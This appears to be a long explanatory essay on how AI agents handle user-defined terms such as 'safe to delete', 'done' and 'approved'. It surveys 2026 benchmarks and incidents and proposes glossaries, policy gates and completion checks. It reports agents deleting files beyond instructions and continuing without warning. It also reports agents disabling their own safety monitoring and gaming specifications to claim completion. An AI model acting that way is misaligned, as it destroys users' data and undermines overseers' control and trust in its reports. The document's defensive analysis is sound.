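These rates don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. For each task, the researchers let a model rewrite the wording up to five times until an agent did the work and caused harm, and they kept the 150 best of 1,046 such cases. Reviewers accepted 84% of a sample of 25 as fair tests, so a few of the "harms" may be reasonable readings of the request. The benchmark exploits the agents' lack of a definition of what they could delete or alter.

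*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a less contrived test, also found many unwanted deletions. It gave agents routine jobs such as deleting a named file, removing a file that didn't belong in a folder, or moving a function to another file. In 8% to 24% of these runs, the agent frameworks smolagents and OpenHands, using three older models including GPT-5, deleted at least one file they hadn't been asked to delete. When the same models only had to write code, this happened in at most 0.5% of runs. Agents may be more likely to delete extra files when moving and deleting files is already part of the job, as it is in the file store.

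OpenHands deleted files it hadn't been asked to delete in 8.5% to 17% of the file-management runs, despite its good record in the tests by Qu and colleagues. The models and tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a good record on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee safe deletion on another.

### Damage to real files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't led to known harm. The researchers examined the effects of the incidents and attacks.

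Deletion accounted for 39% of these cases. Another 44% involved writing, such as replacing a file's contents with made-up data, and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm reached system files, personal files or passwords outside the project folder. Some agents erased whole drives or home folders.

Among the cases where the outcome is known, users could recover their data easily in 31% and with considerable effort in 29%. In the other 40%, they lost some or all of it for good. The share of permanent losses is probably lower among all agents' mistakes, because people are more likely to write publicly about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. But these cases show that an agent can do irreversible damage when it gets "safe to delete" wrong.

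In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it continued without warning that anything had gone wrong.

Each of the 290 reports can have more than one cause. In 50, the agent understood the task but applied it too widely. In 38 it ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 compaction had removed the instruction, as Summer Yue believes happened with her inbox. In one case that comes close to a stipulated definition, a user told an agent to delete only files that the agent had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. The agent could have checked that condition for each file. Other agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename, which is a mistake about the action, not about which files qualified.

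### How far does a yes extend?

An agent can also overstep by treating approval of one action as approval of another. In the file store, typing APPROVE with a batch number approves only that batch. Coding tools often define approval much more broadly. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt in which Codex asks permission to replace one word in one file outside the project. One option is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` is a general command for editing files, a user who picks this option to save time may have agreed in advance to later edits of other files.

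In such a case, the model may have interpreted "approved" correctly. The tool runs commands under its own definition, in which the user's approval covers a whole kind of command. The user's narrower definition may be intact in the context and still have no effect on the tool.

A single approval can also cover more than the user realises. Approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever the script does, including any deletions. Prompts with too little information were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, some of them among those 31, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. Counting every action in those sessions as approved would make the word useless for protecting files.

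One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, but the setting didn't limit deletions to duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. We can't tell whether it treated the change as permission to delete other things or made a separate mistake. Chu's experiments, described earlier, are more direct evidence that agents can treat approval for one deletion as approval for others.

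### Incidents since September 2026

Recent incidents show why it is hard to tell from the damage alone whether an agent assumed it had approval. In the clearest example, OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

A similar-looking incident in September probably had a different cause. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent repairing software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. It followed them into the live files, deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes, and damaged the project's version history beyond recovery.

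*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Nobody has independently verified this account. If it is right, the agent had a clear standing instruction but no definition of "the copy". It seems to have been wrong about where the files were, so it may have thought it was obeying. A definition based on where files are stored, rather than on which folder the agent opened to reach them, would have put the live files off limits, though the agent would still have had to check each location before deleting anything.

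In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered the files through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports. Claude attributed the deletion to its own "carelessness", but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what went wrong. The article mentions no definitions or rules about deletion, and says the cause could have been a misread instruction, a software fault or overly broad access. Renumbering pages doesn't normally involve deleting other documents, so the ordinary meaning of the request should have been enough to protect them.

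Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server, and again we don't know of any definition of what it was allowed to delete. Its ability to erase a finished season doesn't show that it had permission to. Without the agent's instructions, we can't tell whether it assumed it had permission, misunderstood what was on the server, or followed a careless instruction.

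## When is the definition at fault, and not the agent?

A definition is at fault when it leaves a case open or settles it in a way the user didn't want. The agent is at fault when the definition was clear and the agent did something else. All three are specification failures, which are bad outcomes that occur because what the agent was told, or thought it was told, differs from what the user wanted. They are easy to confuse because each can end with the wrong file deleted, and benchmarks sometimes count gaps in the rules as agent errors. In this section, the codebook audit tests definitions. The other studies mostly test written policies, which mix definitions with standing instructions, and none follows an agent through a task as long as the file store task.

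### Three failures in the file store

Suppose antivirus software scanned 30 of the 70 qualifying files last week. If a scan counts as opening, those 30 fail the 180-day condition, and only 40 files are safe to delete. The definition doesn't settle whether a scan counts, so an agent could defend either deleting the 30 files or keeping them.

Now suppose the agent deletes "old_draft_2", although its owner never released it. The definition settled that case, and the agent departed from it.

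In the third failure, 20 of the 70 files have their only backup on a server that the IT department will wipe on Friday. Each has a verified backup today, so the agent deletes them as instructed, and by Saturday they are permanently lost. The user wanted a backup that would last but didn't say so.

For a file $x$, let $D(x)$ be the result of applying the definition to $x$, $A(x)$ the agent's action, and $W(x)$ what the user would want after learning all the facts.

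| Failure | Condition | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open case | $D(x)$ gives no verdict | Scanned files | The user decides and adds a sentence |
| Departure | $A(x) \neq D(x)$ | "old_draft_2" | Change the agent, or check its actions |
| Faulty definition | $A(x) = D(x) \neq W(x)$ | Files on the doomed server | The user revises the definition |

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between agents that break a written policy and agents that are "compliant but wrong". In its tests of ways for agents to learn from past tasks, the existing methods, which treat the written policy as correct, almost never succeeded when the policy was the problem. A more obedient agent would leave "old_draft_2" alone but would still delete the 20 files.

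### The words inside a definition

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. General words have clear cases and also doubtful ones that the word alone can't settle, a feature Hart called open texture. He thought lawmakers could never remove it completely, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Rules of interpretation don't remove it either, since they also consist of general words.

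The same applies to "safe to delete". The user has defined it using "opened", "verified" and "released", which have doubtful cases too. For example, it is unclear whether an owner who writes "I think we're finished with this" has released the file. A further definition could exclude virus scans by counting only openings "by a person", but then somebody has to decide whether a script that a person started counts. Each further definition can still reduce the number of doubtful files, which is all the user needs.

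Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by asking many raters whether a rule permits particular cases. If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgment that it does, from 0 to 1, the disagreement about that case is

$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$$

A case's ambiguity score is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. If nine of the user's ten colleagues say a scanned file can still be safe to delete, the score is 0.36, and if five do, it is 1. The ambiguity of the whole rule is the average over the chosen cases, so it depends on which cases somebody thought to include.

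In a test with rules that sounded clearer or vaguer than they were, this method separated the ambiguous rules from the clear ones, while asking a model to rate their ambiguity directly did not. A model simulated the raters, and the researchers call their validation preliminary. But the result fits the file store example, where "unopened for 180 days" sounds exact but doesn't specify whether a virus scan counts as opening a file.

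### One clause, opposite answers

In τ²-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker for a simulated airline or shop and must follow a written policy. The benchmark has one expected result for each task. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) audited the policies and found 17 loopholes, places where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. Fifteen were in the airline policy. Some involve undefined terms, such as whether "business flight" includes a ticket the passenger upgraded later.

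The best example is a policy that forbids changing the flights on basic economy tickets but allows any passenger to change cabin. The expected answer in one task was that a passenger could upgrade first and then change the flight, but in another it was that they could not. GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 told the customer in the first task that an upgrade would make the change possible, while Kimi-K2-Thinking held that the restriction would still apply after the upgrade. In one run of the second task, however, Kimi tried upgrading the ticket so that the flight could be changed.

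τ³-bench, a revised version of the benchmark, left the policy unchanged but rewrote the customers' instructions. The first customer now asks for the upgrade and the second refuses it. Cao considers these opposite answers the strongest evidence that the clause is ambiguous. I think that goes too far for the revised tasks, because one rule could produce both answers. Cao states this rule, which tells agents not to propose an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer asks. But the rule isn't in the policy, and neither customer asked for an upgrade in the original tasks.

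GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on the seven tasks affected by loopholes and in 65% of its runs on the other airline tasks. For the other two models, the gap was only about five points. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's score should have dropped least. The argument is reasonable, but seven tasks are too few to make it conclusive. Kimi's scores are also hard to interpret, since tool errors or missing data cut short seven of its eight runs on two of the tasks.

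The shop's policy had two loopholes, but neither affected any results. Once an agent had modified an order, the software rejected further changes, so it didn't matter how the agent read the policy.

#### Is the rule wrong, or the answer key?

Under the policy, the airline may offer a certificate to a customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel", after making the change. In one task, the expected answer gave a certificate to a customer whose booking didn't change. Choi and colleagues treat that answer as what the airline really requires and conclude that the policy is wrong to tie compensation to a change. Cao thinks the policy can be read with or without that condition and proposes a sentence that states it explicitly. τ³-bench removed the certificate from the expected answer.

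An agent that refuses the certificate is therefore following a faulty rule according to Choi and colleagues, but a sound one according to τ³-bench. Nobody can settle which is right, because there is no real airline to ask. Choi and colleagues knew that others regarded such mismatches as errors in the answer key, and deliberately reused them to imitate policies that have fallen behind what an organisation wants. That is fine for testing whether agents learn from corrections. But to call a definition faulty in a real job, we need some evidence besides the definition itself to show what the user wanted.

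### Separating unclear rules from missed ones

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give a procedure for deciding what caused a model's mistakes. They had Llama-3.3-70B label texts using two published codebooks, found the labels it confused most, and read five to ten texts for each kind of confusion. If the written rule clearly supported the answer key's label, they blamed the model. If the rule clearly supported the model's label, or if the answer key gave nearly identical texts different labels, they blamed the answer key. They blamed the codebook only if its wording was incomplete or contradictory and they could repair it without changing the concept. They put cases that required a new decision about the concept in a separate category.

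In the file store, the agent could reasonably propose that a virus scan doesn't count as opening a file, because the 180 days are meant to show whether people still use it. But only the user can decide whether a backup counts as verified before anybody has tried to restore from it, because that depends on how much risk the user accepts.

In one codebook on political violence in Pakistan, the definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification allowed the label whenever somebody found a body with bullet wounds. The model often labelled killings as assassinations when the expected label was "other". Tai and Li added the missing condition that the report must indicate deliberate targeting, and gave "other" a proper definition. On 1,045 new texts, the score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The model found only 46% of cases in another category,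 but Tai and Li left its rule unchanged because similar reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different expected labels. Rewriting the rule to raise the score would have meant fitting it to those inconsistent labels.

The other codebook, about how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits, shows how much a written definition can leave out. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the original coders reached 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many doubtful cases in conversation without writing the answers down. A user who has worked with the file store for years has probably also settled cases that the written definition doesn't cover, and the agent has only the text.

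Wording that is clearer to one model may not be clearer to another. A revision based on the errors of a second model, Gemma, raised Gemma's score on the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Tai and Li point out that a higher score shows only that the labels agree better with the expected ones, not that the new wording captures the concept better.

### Cases with more than one valid reading

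Amazon accepts returns of items in "unused condition", but it is unclear whether a blender is unused if the customer ran it once to test it. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 return requests around such ambiguities and paired each with ten simulated customers. Four models, including GPT-5, handled all 400 conversations. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a replacement, a refusal and a referral to a human.

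All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the conversations, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Two human annotators who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially.

Individual models were also inconsistent. Two runs of the same model on the same conversation agreed 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. Borkakoty and colleagues contrast these rates with the 4.2%, but this exaggerates the differences between models, because four answers are less likely to match than two.

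The agent's assigned personality also influenced the outcome, as agents with a "very helpful" persona refused fewer returns than agents with a "direct" one under the same policy. When a definition leaves a case open, a factor the user would consider irrelevant may decide it. When the researchers gave the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, the score for following the policy rose by 0.26, with individual ratings on a five-point scale.

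A fair test of an agent should accept any defensible reading of a case the definition leaves open, but it can still require consistency. Keeping all 30 scanned files is defensible, and deleting all 30 may be too, but deleting only 17 isn't, unless the agent can point to a relevant difference between those and the other 13. The agent should also record which reading it chose, so that the user can correct it once for all the files.

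### Meeting the letter of "done"

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a goal while defeating their purpose. The user's definition of "done" accepts a logged reason in place of a deletion, so an agent could delete nothing, log all 400 files with the reason "not reviewed", and truthfully report that it was done, even though the user's store would still be full. This differs from the false reports in the section on "done", where the work didn't meet the requirements.

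One of GPT-5's runs on the airline benchmark comes close to this. A customer had complained about a delay, and the agent concluded that it had to change the booking before it could issue a certificate. So it changed the customer's flights to meet that condition, then issued a $150 certificate. The condition was presumably meant to compensate people whose plans a delay had upset. Cao doesn't call this gaming, and GPT-5 may sincerely have thought the airline required a change. Borkakoty and colleagues mention another case from the same benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the policy to reach a valid but unintended result.

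Whether a workaround counts as gaming depends on the rule's purpose, which people can disagree about. Upgrading a ticket and then changing the flight is good service to a customer who needs to travel on another day, but it may defeat the restriction an airline places on its cheap tickets. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) covers a simpler case. If Claude can't find a real fix for failing software tests, it should tell the user instead of writing code that just forces the tests to pass. The file agent could likewise say that it hasn't reviewed the files, even though the definition of "done" would let it stop.

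### Should a definition ever yield?

There is a good case for always keeping to the user's definition. The user is entitled to set the terms of the job, and can check 400 decisions against three written conditions but not against the agent's unwritten guess about what the user would have wanted. That guess may also be wrong. An agent that thinks "the user surely wants this junk gone" could be falling back on the ordinary meaning of "safe to delete" and mistaking it for insight into the user's intentions.

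One reason to look at intent is that nobody foresees everything. In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park with a working wartime truck that some citizens want to mount there as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe has little to do with monuments. So even when a case seems clear, we may have to ask what the rule is for. The stakes are higher for an agent that can act, as in OpenAI's (2025) example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

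The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tries to accommodate both positions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the central passage, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should point out overlooked consequences, and it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might decide as a decision already made. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),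 minimising harm under the Spec includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants something done, but should respect the user's wishes when the decision is theirs to make. The constitution says rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but it generally favors judgment because following rules rigidly can defeat their purpose. In Mowshowitz's view, the two documents still differ because the Spec is built on rules of action and the constitution on character.

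#### The server that IT will wipe

Suppose that while checking who owns a file, the agent reads an email from the IT department saying it will wipe the backup server on Friday. The agent now knows that 20 files meet the definition and that deleting them will probably destroy the last copies.

An agent that considers only the definition deletes the 20 files. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the user loses the files. An agent that acts on its own view of the user's intent might decide that "verified backup" must mean a lasting one, and log the files as "not safe to delete". That saves them, but it changes the meaning of the user's term, and the log doesn't show the change.

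It is better for the agent to keep the definition and leave the 20 files in place. The user's instruction was to delete *only* what is safe to delete, which allows the agent to delete these files but doesn't require it to do so immediately. The agent can log them as meeting all three conditions, give the wipe as its reason for keeping them, and ask the user what to do. The log still uses "safe to delete" in the user's sense. The task can also still be "done", since every file is either deleted or logged with a reason.

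Both companies' documents support this answer. The Spec tells models to raise overlooked consequences, and the constitution recommends particular caution before destructive actions, when pausing for a person is most likely to be worth the delay. The documents give less guidance for cases where waiting would also do harm, for example if the full store will stop a production system tonight and nobody can reach the user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

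Evidence about the user's intent can justify keeping a file that meets the definition until the user answers, but it can't justify deleting one that doesn't, because a wrong deletion may be permanent. If somebody opened "old_draft_2" last week, the file doesn't meet the definition, and the agent shouldn't delete it just because it is sure the user would want it gone.

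## How can a definition be made to hold, and how can that be tested?

A user can make a definition more likely to hold by adding examples of what it includes and excludes, and by having software outside the agent check the actions that depend on it. The examples help while the definition is in the model's context, and the checks can still protect the user's files after the agent has lost the definition or gone back to the ordinary meaning. Researchers have tested these measures separately, mostly on rules and permissions, but nobody seems to have tested whether they keep an agent using a user's own definitions throughout a long task.

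### Examples and counterexamples

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) compares two ways of writing 28 rules for coding agents' actions. Each rule describes a kind of action, such as permanently deleting data or reading passwords, and a model checks whether a proposed action fits the description. The rule texts work much like definitions, because a separate setting determines whether to allow, block or ask about a matching action.

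Each rule has a one-sentence short version and a long version that adds examples and counterexamples. The short version for permanent deletion covers deleting or clearing files and other stored data, but not moving them to a recoverable trash. In the long version, emptying a file counts, and so does removing a folder, even if the removal is labeled safe in a comment. A dry run doesn't count, nor does writing a note that contains a delete command.

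Jev 1.14 found 89.3% of the rule matches in a set of test actions with the short version and 98.2% with the long version, which includes examples. The number of harmless actions it flagged fell from 77 of 252 (30.6%) to 12 (4.8%). All 23 models in the comparison found more matches with the examples, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 22 of the 23 also did so on new scenarios.

The examples seem to help by showing where the boundary is. The ten strongest models did almost as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions. Three strong models also kept most of the gain when the same information appeared as ordinary paragraphs.

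These results call for caution, partly because Beno works for Agent Approve, whose product uses these rules. The 2,643 test actions were synthetic, and models wrote and checked the labels, with limited human review. The labels also followed the boundaries in the long version, so, as Beno acknowledges, some of the misses with the short version may be reasonable readings of a vague sentence. Part of the improvement therefore came from settling open cases. That is what a user needs, but it doesn't show that examples make a model more likely to obey a rule. Each model also judged one action at a time with the rule in view, which is much easier than remembering the rule for hundreds of steps.

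In the file store, the most useful examples are diverging cases and cases that the original wording left open:

> "Safe to delete" means that nobody has opened the file for 180 days, it has a verified backup, and its owner has released it. A polished report that meets all three conditions is safe to delete, but an untidy draft that somebody opened last week is not. A virus scan does not count as opening a file. A backup counts as verified only after a successful test restore.

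If the user later changes 180 days to 90, the examples need checking too, because models often follow examples that conflict with a definition.

### A new word or a familiar one?

The user could also avoid the phrase "safe to delete" and call the qualifying files "velk". Wu and Xiao found that models that lack a definition make fewer mistakes about made-up words than about redefined common ones. A made-up word also makes a lost definition easier to detect, since a program can search each summary for "velk" and flag any that use the word without defining it.

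But a coined word hides the purpose of the definition. From "safe to delete", an agent can infer that the user wants to avoid losing anything useful, which helps when a case is unclear. People also have to learn the new word, and an agent might gradually replace it with a more natural term, such as "stale files".

A marked label such as "SAFE-180" might be a good compromise, because it hints at the purpose and shows that the phrase has a special meaning, as capital letters do in a contract. Nobody seems to have compared such labels with plain phrases in agent tasks. They are probably most useful in tasks with compaction or hand-overs, where the definition is most likely to be lost.

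### A glossary with versions

Keeping definitions in a glossary outside the conversation protects their wording. Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose such a glossary for data about heating and cooling equipment, where the same abbreviation can mean different things on different machines. Each entry has a definition, the equipment it applies to, the source passage that authorises it, a version number and an owner. Each decision record includes the version of the glossary that the agent used.

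For the file store, the definition would use 180 days in version 1 and 90 days in version 2. If the user regrets the change, they can check the log to find which deletions relied on version 2. The agent should be able to read the glossary but not edit it, and the system should restore the current entries after every compaction.

This mainly addresses lost and outdated definitions. Somebody has to spend time maintaining the entries, which also take up some of the context. To save space, Akhtar and Freeman would supply only the entries for terms that appear in the material at hand. This could fail if the defined term is "safe to delete" but the agent's notes say "stale files", because a search of the notes for the term would find nothing.

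In *Facts as First Class Objects*, looking up an entry by its exact name returned the right fact every time, even from a store of 10,000 facts, too many for the model's context window. But an agent can retrieve the right definition and still apply the term's ordinary meaning. Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured whether their glossary makes decisions more accurate.

### Treating "done" as a proposal

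A completion auditor is a separate check that must accept a claim of "done" before the system accepts it. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds one to an agent that operates desktop software. One component plans the next step, another carries it out, and a verifier looks for evidence that it worked. Each requirement starts as pending, and only the verifier can mark it as verified or withdraw that mark.

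In one task, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document, but the verifier found no image file on the disk. The step stayed pending until the agent created the file another way.

The researchers compared this verifier with one that judged only from screenshots, using 354 finished runs. It accepted 81% of the truly completed tasks, while the screenshot verifier accepted 67%. It therefore wrongly rejected fewer good results, which is a different benefit from catching false claims. The published scores imply that more than a quarter of the completions it accepted were actually failures, about the same share as with screenshots. The researchers also examined 83 failed runs and traced 30% of them mainly to the verifier.

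These were ordinary task requirements, and the verifier had trouble when success depended on how a page looked. The file store is an easier case because "done" has an exact definition. A short program can confirm that every listed file is either gone or logged with a reason, and that the log matches the store. It would catch the mismatch in the earlier example between 68 logged deletions and 70 missing files.

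Such a program uses almost no resources, and it catches both skipped checks and reports that contradict the evidence. But it can't undo a wrong deletion, and it would accept a log that gives "not reviewed" as the reason for all 400 files, because such a log meets the definition.

### Approving one action at a time

Other systems besides Codex also define approval more broadly than the user does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain's approval function and ChatGPT Actions attach approval to a tool rather than to the literal command. If such a system also offers "always allow", one click can approve every later deletion.

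In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present ConLeash, a system that ties the user's approval to a boundary, such as reading files within one folder. They replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had allowed. A tool-level "always allow" caught none of these. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether to ask, caught 6, and ConLeash caught 278. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and only ConLeash flagged it.

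The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the 291 calls using ConLeash's definition of a boundary. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode instead checks for commands that are dangerous in themselves.

ConLeash uses a model to work out the boundary of each call, which takes 4.69 seconds. Checking every call this way would add more than an hour and a half to the file store's 1,200 lookups and up to 70 deletions, though reusing saved results would reduce this. ConLeash also can't express time limits such as "allow for today", or rules as vague as "don't touch my photos".

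A narrower kind of approval would suit the file store better. *Agenra* (2026) describes permits that cover one exact call and can be used only once, even if the call fails. If the user types "APPROVE 4", software could issue a permit to delete the files listed in batch 4. The software would read the user's own message, so a false approval in the agent's summary would have no effect.

The user can still approve a bad batch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

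| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall pattern is clear. People often miss a problem that depends on earlier events, even when the prompt shows the exact action. So a prompt for batch 4 should include a line like "two of these ten files were opened this month", and not just list ten names. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so "approved" shouldn't be the only protection.

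### Policy gates

A policy gate checks a proposed action before it runs. For "safe to delete", the gate can be ordinary code that checks the three conditions for each file. If any condition fails, the gate blocks the deletion, even if the agent has lost the definition, gone back to the ordinary meaning or become too lenient about backups.

Some conditions need interpretation. Code can detect whether a box marked "released" is ticked, but a person or a model has to decide whether "I think we're finished with this" is a release. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that makes this distinction for users' corrections to coding agents. It writes a program for rules that code can check directly and uses a model for rules that need interpretation. Before activating a check, it generates three to nine test cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and at least one to which it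 doesn't apply.

If a rule remains ambiguous, *TellOnce* leaves it inactive and doesn't show it to the agent. That may be reasonable for a rule about coding style, but it would be dangerous for one about deletions. When the release condition is unclear, the gate should keep the file and prompt for clarification.

Gates can be fast and cheap. With the longer rule texts, Jev took a median of 120 milliseconds per request and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. At those rates, checking all 1,270 calls in the file store would take about two and a half minutes and cost about 58 cents. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a gate that tracked where each file's contents came from reduced one agent's rate of harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%.

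A gate acts only on proposed deletions, so it would stop the agent from deleting the 65 files it should keep but do nothing about the 15 it wrongly leaves in place. The completion program could find those by listing every remaining file that meets the definition. The gate also has to cover every way the agent can delete files, including scripts that it writes and runs. If the gate uses a model, the model must be given the whole action. When Beno cut off long actions, most models missed far more matches, although this test had only 20 actions. A gate also enforces a definition even if it is faulty, so it would let the agent delete files whose only backup disappears on Friday.

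### What existing tests leave out

No published benchmark appears to give an agent a stipulated definition and then test whether the agent still uses it after long work and compaction, with cases where the stipulated and ordinary meanings give different answers. Several benchmarks test something similar.

In their compaction tests, Wang and colleagues used rules that don't define words, and Goworek and Dubossarsky put only one sentence between a redefinition and the test. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests agents after compaction but gives them the original task instruction again, so it can't show what happens when a definition in that instruction is lost.

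*Facts as First Class Objects* used 20 project constraints that differ from common defaults, such as a limit of seven retries instead of three. After one round of compaction, 91% of the constraints remained, falling to 62% after two and 46% after three. The model carried on confidently and broke the constraints it had lost. But when the researchers asked directly for facts that a summary had dropped, it said that it didn't have them and never invented an answer. A test should therefore check what the agent does with the files, since a direct question may draw its attention to the gap.

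*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest method for testing a word. Two agents each judge whether a term applies to the same set of cases, and the term passes if they rarely contradict each other. The researchers repeat the test at intervals to detect drift. However, agreement doesn't show that either agent is right, because both may be using the ordinary meaning instead of the stipulated one. In the file store, a tester can check the agent's decisions against the user's definition.

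### A test on the 400 files

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure because an agent can score well without using the definition. An agent that uses only the ordinary meaning handles 320 of the 400 files correctly and scores 80%. An agent that deletes nothing scores 82.5%, because 330 files should stay.

The tester therefore sets aside 40 of the 80 diverging cases: 30 files that look disposable but should stay and 10 that look valuable but qualify for deletion. A program prepares the answer key from the records, and the tester leaves out any file that the definition doesn't settle. An agent that relies on appearance gets all 40 wrong. One that keeps everything gets 30 right, so the tester should report results for the two groups separately.

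If the store were much larger, a small model could help choose the files. Wu and Xiao gave Qwen2.5-7B their contract questions, with an answer key but no definitions, and ranked the questions by how little probability it gave the right answer. The 23% ranked hardest accounted for an estimated 66% of a larger model's errors. A test of only such questions would overstate the normal error rate but find weaknesses quickly.

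The agent works on a simulated store, where the delete command only records the request. It receives the three definitions and then processes the other 360 files. At 500 tokens per lookup, this adds 540,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token window. The tester can therefore switch off automatic compaction and start it by hand. At each of four points, the tester copies the agent's whole state, gives the copy the 40 files as its next batch and then discards the copy. The main agent never receives these files, so later copies have no earlier answers to repeat.

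1. The first probe comes at the start, right after the definitions.
2. The second comes after the 360 files, with the full history still in the context.
3. The third comes immediately after compaction.
4. The fourth uses the compacted history with the user's exact definition added back.

Suppose the agent gets 38, 34, 22 and 37 files right. These numbers are invented. The Wilson interval, which Schoenegger and colleagues use in a one-sided form, gives a range for the true success rate:

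$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers, $n$ is 40, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Probe | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 38 of 40 | 83% to 99% |
| After long work | 34 of 40 | 71% to 93% |
| After compaction | 22 of 40 | 40% to 69% |
| With the definition restored | 37 of 40 | 80% to 97% |

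The intervals are wide enough that even 40 correct answers out of 40 would not establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The one-sided formula requires at least 52 correct answers with no mistakes.

#### Reading the differences

The drop from 38 to 34 correct is weak evidence that the definition lost influence while it was still in the context. Both probes use the same 40 files, so the tester can count how many changed. The evidence is strongest if four files went from right to wrong and none went the other way. Even then, if changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Reliably detecting a drop from 95% to 85% would take about 140 independent decisions at each point.

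The drop from 34 to 22 is much harder to explain by chance. The probability of getting such a lopsided result by chance is between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 44, depending on how many files changed in each direction. The second and third probes came after the same work, so compaction is the likely cause.

The errors can show which part of the definition was lost. With 18 errors and only 10 files that qualify for deletion, at least eight must be wrong deletions, so excessive caution can't explain all of them. But an agent that had fully reverted to the ordinary meaning would score 0, not 22. The summary may have kept part of the definition, such as the 180 days, and dropped the owner's release. In that case, the wrongly deleted files should mostly be ones that lack only a release.

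The tester should also read the summary. Salle and colleagues had a model count the rules in each summary and treat a rule as dropped unless it could find the sentence that stated it. One researcher labelled 110 summaries by hand to check the model's judgments. The same method would work for each condition in the definition of "safe to delete".

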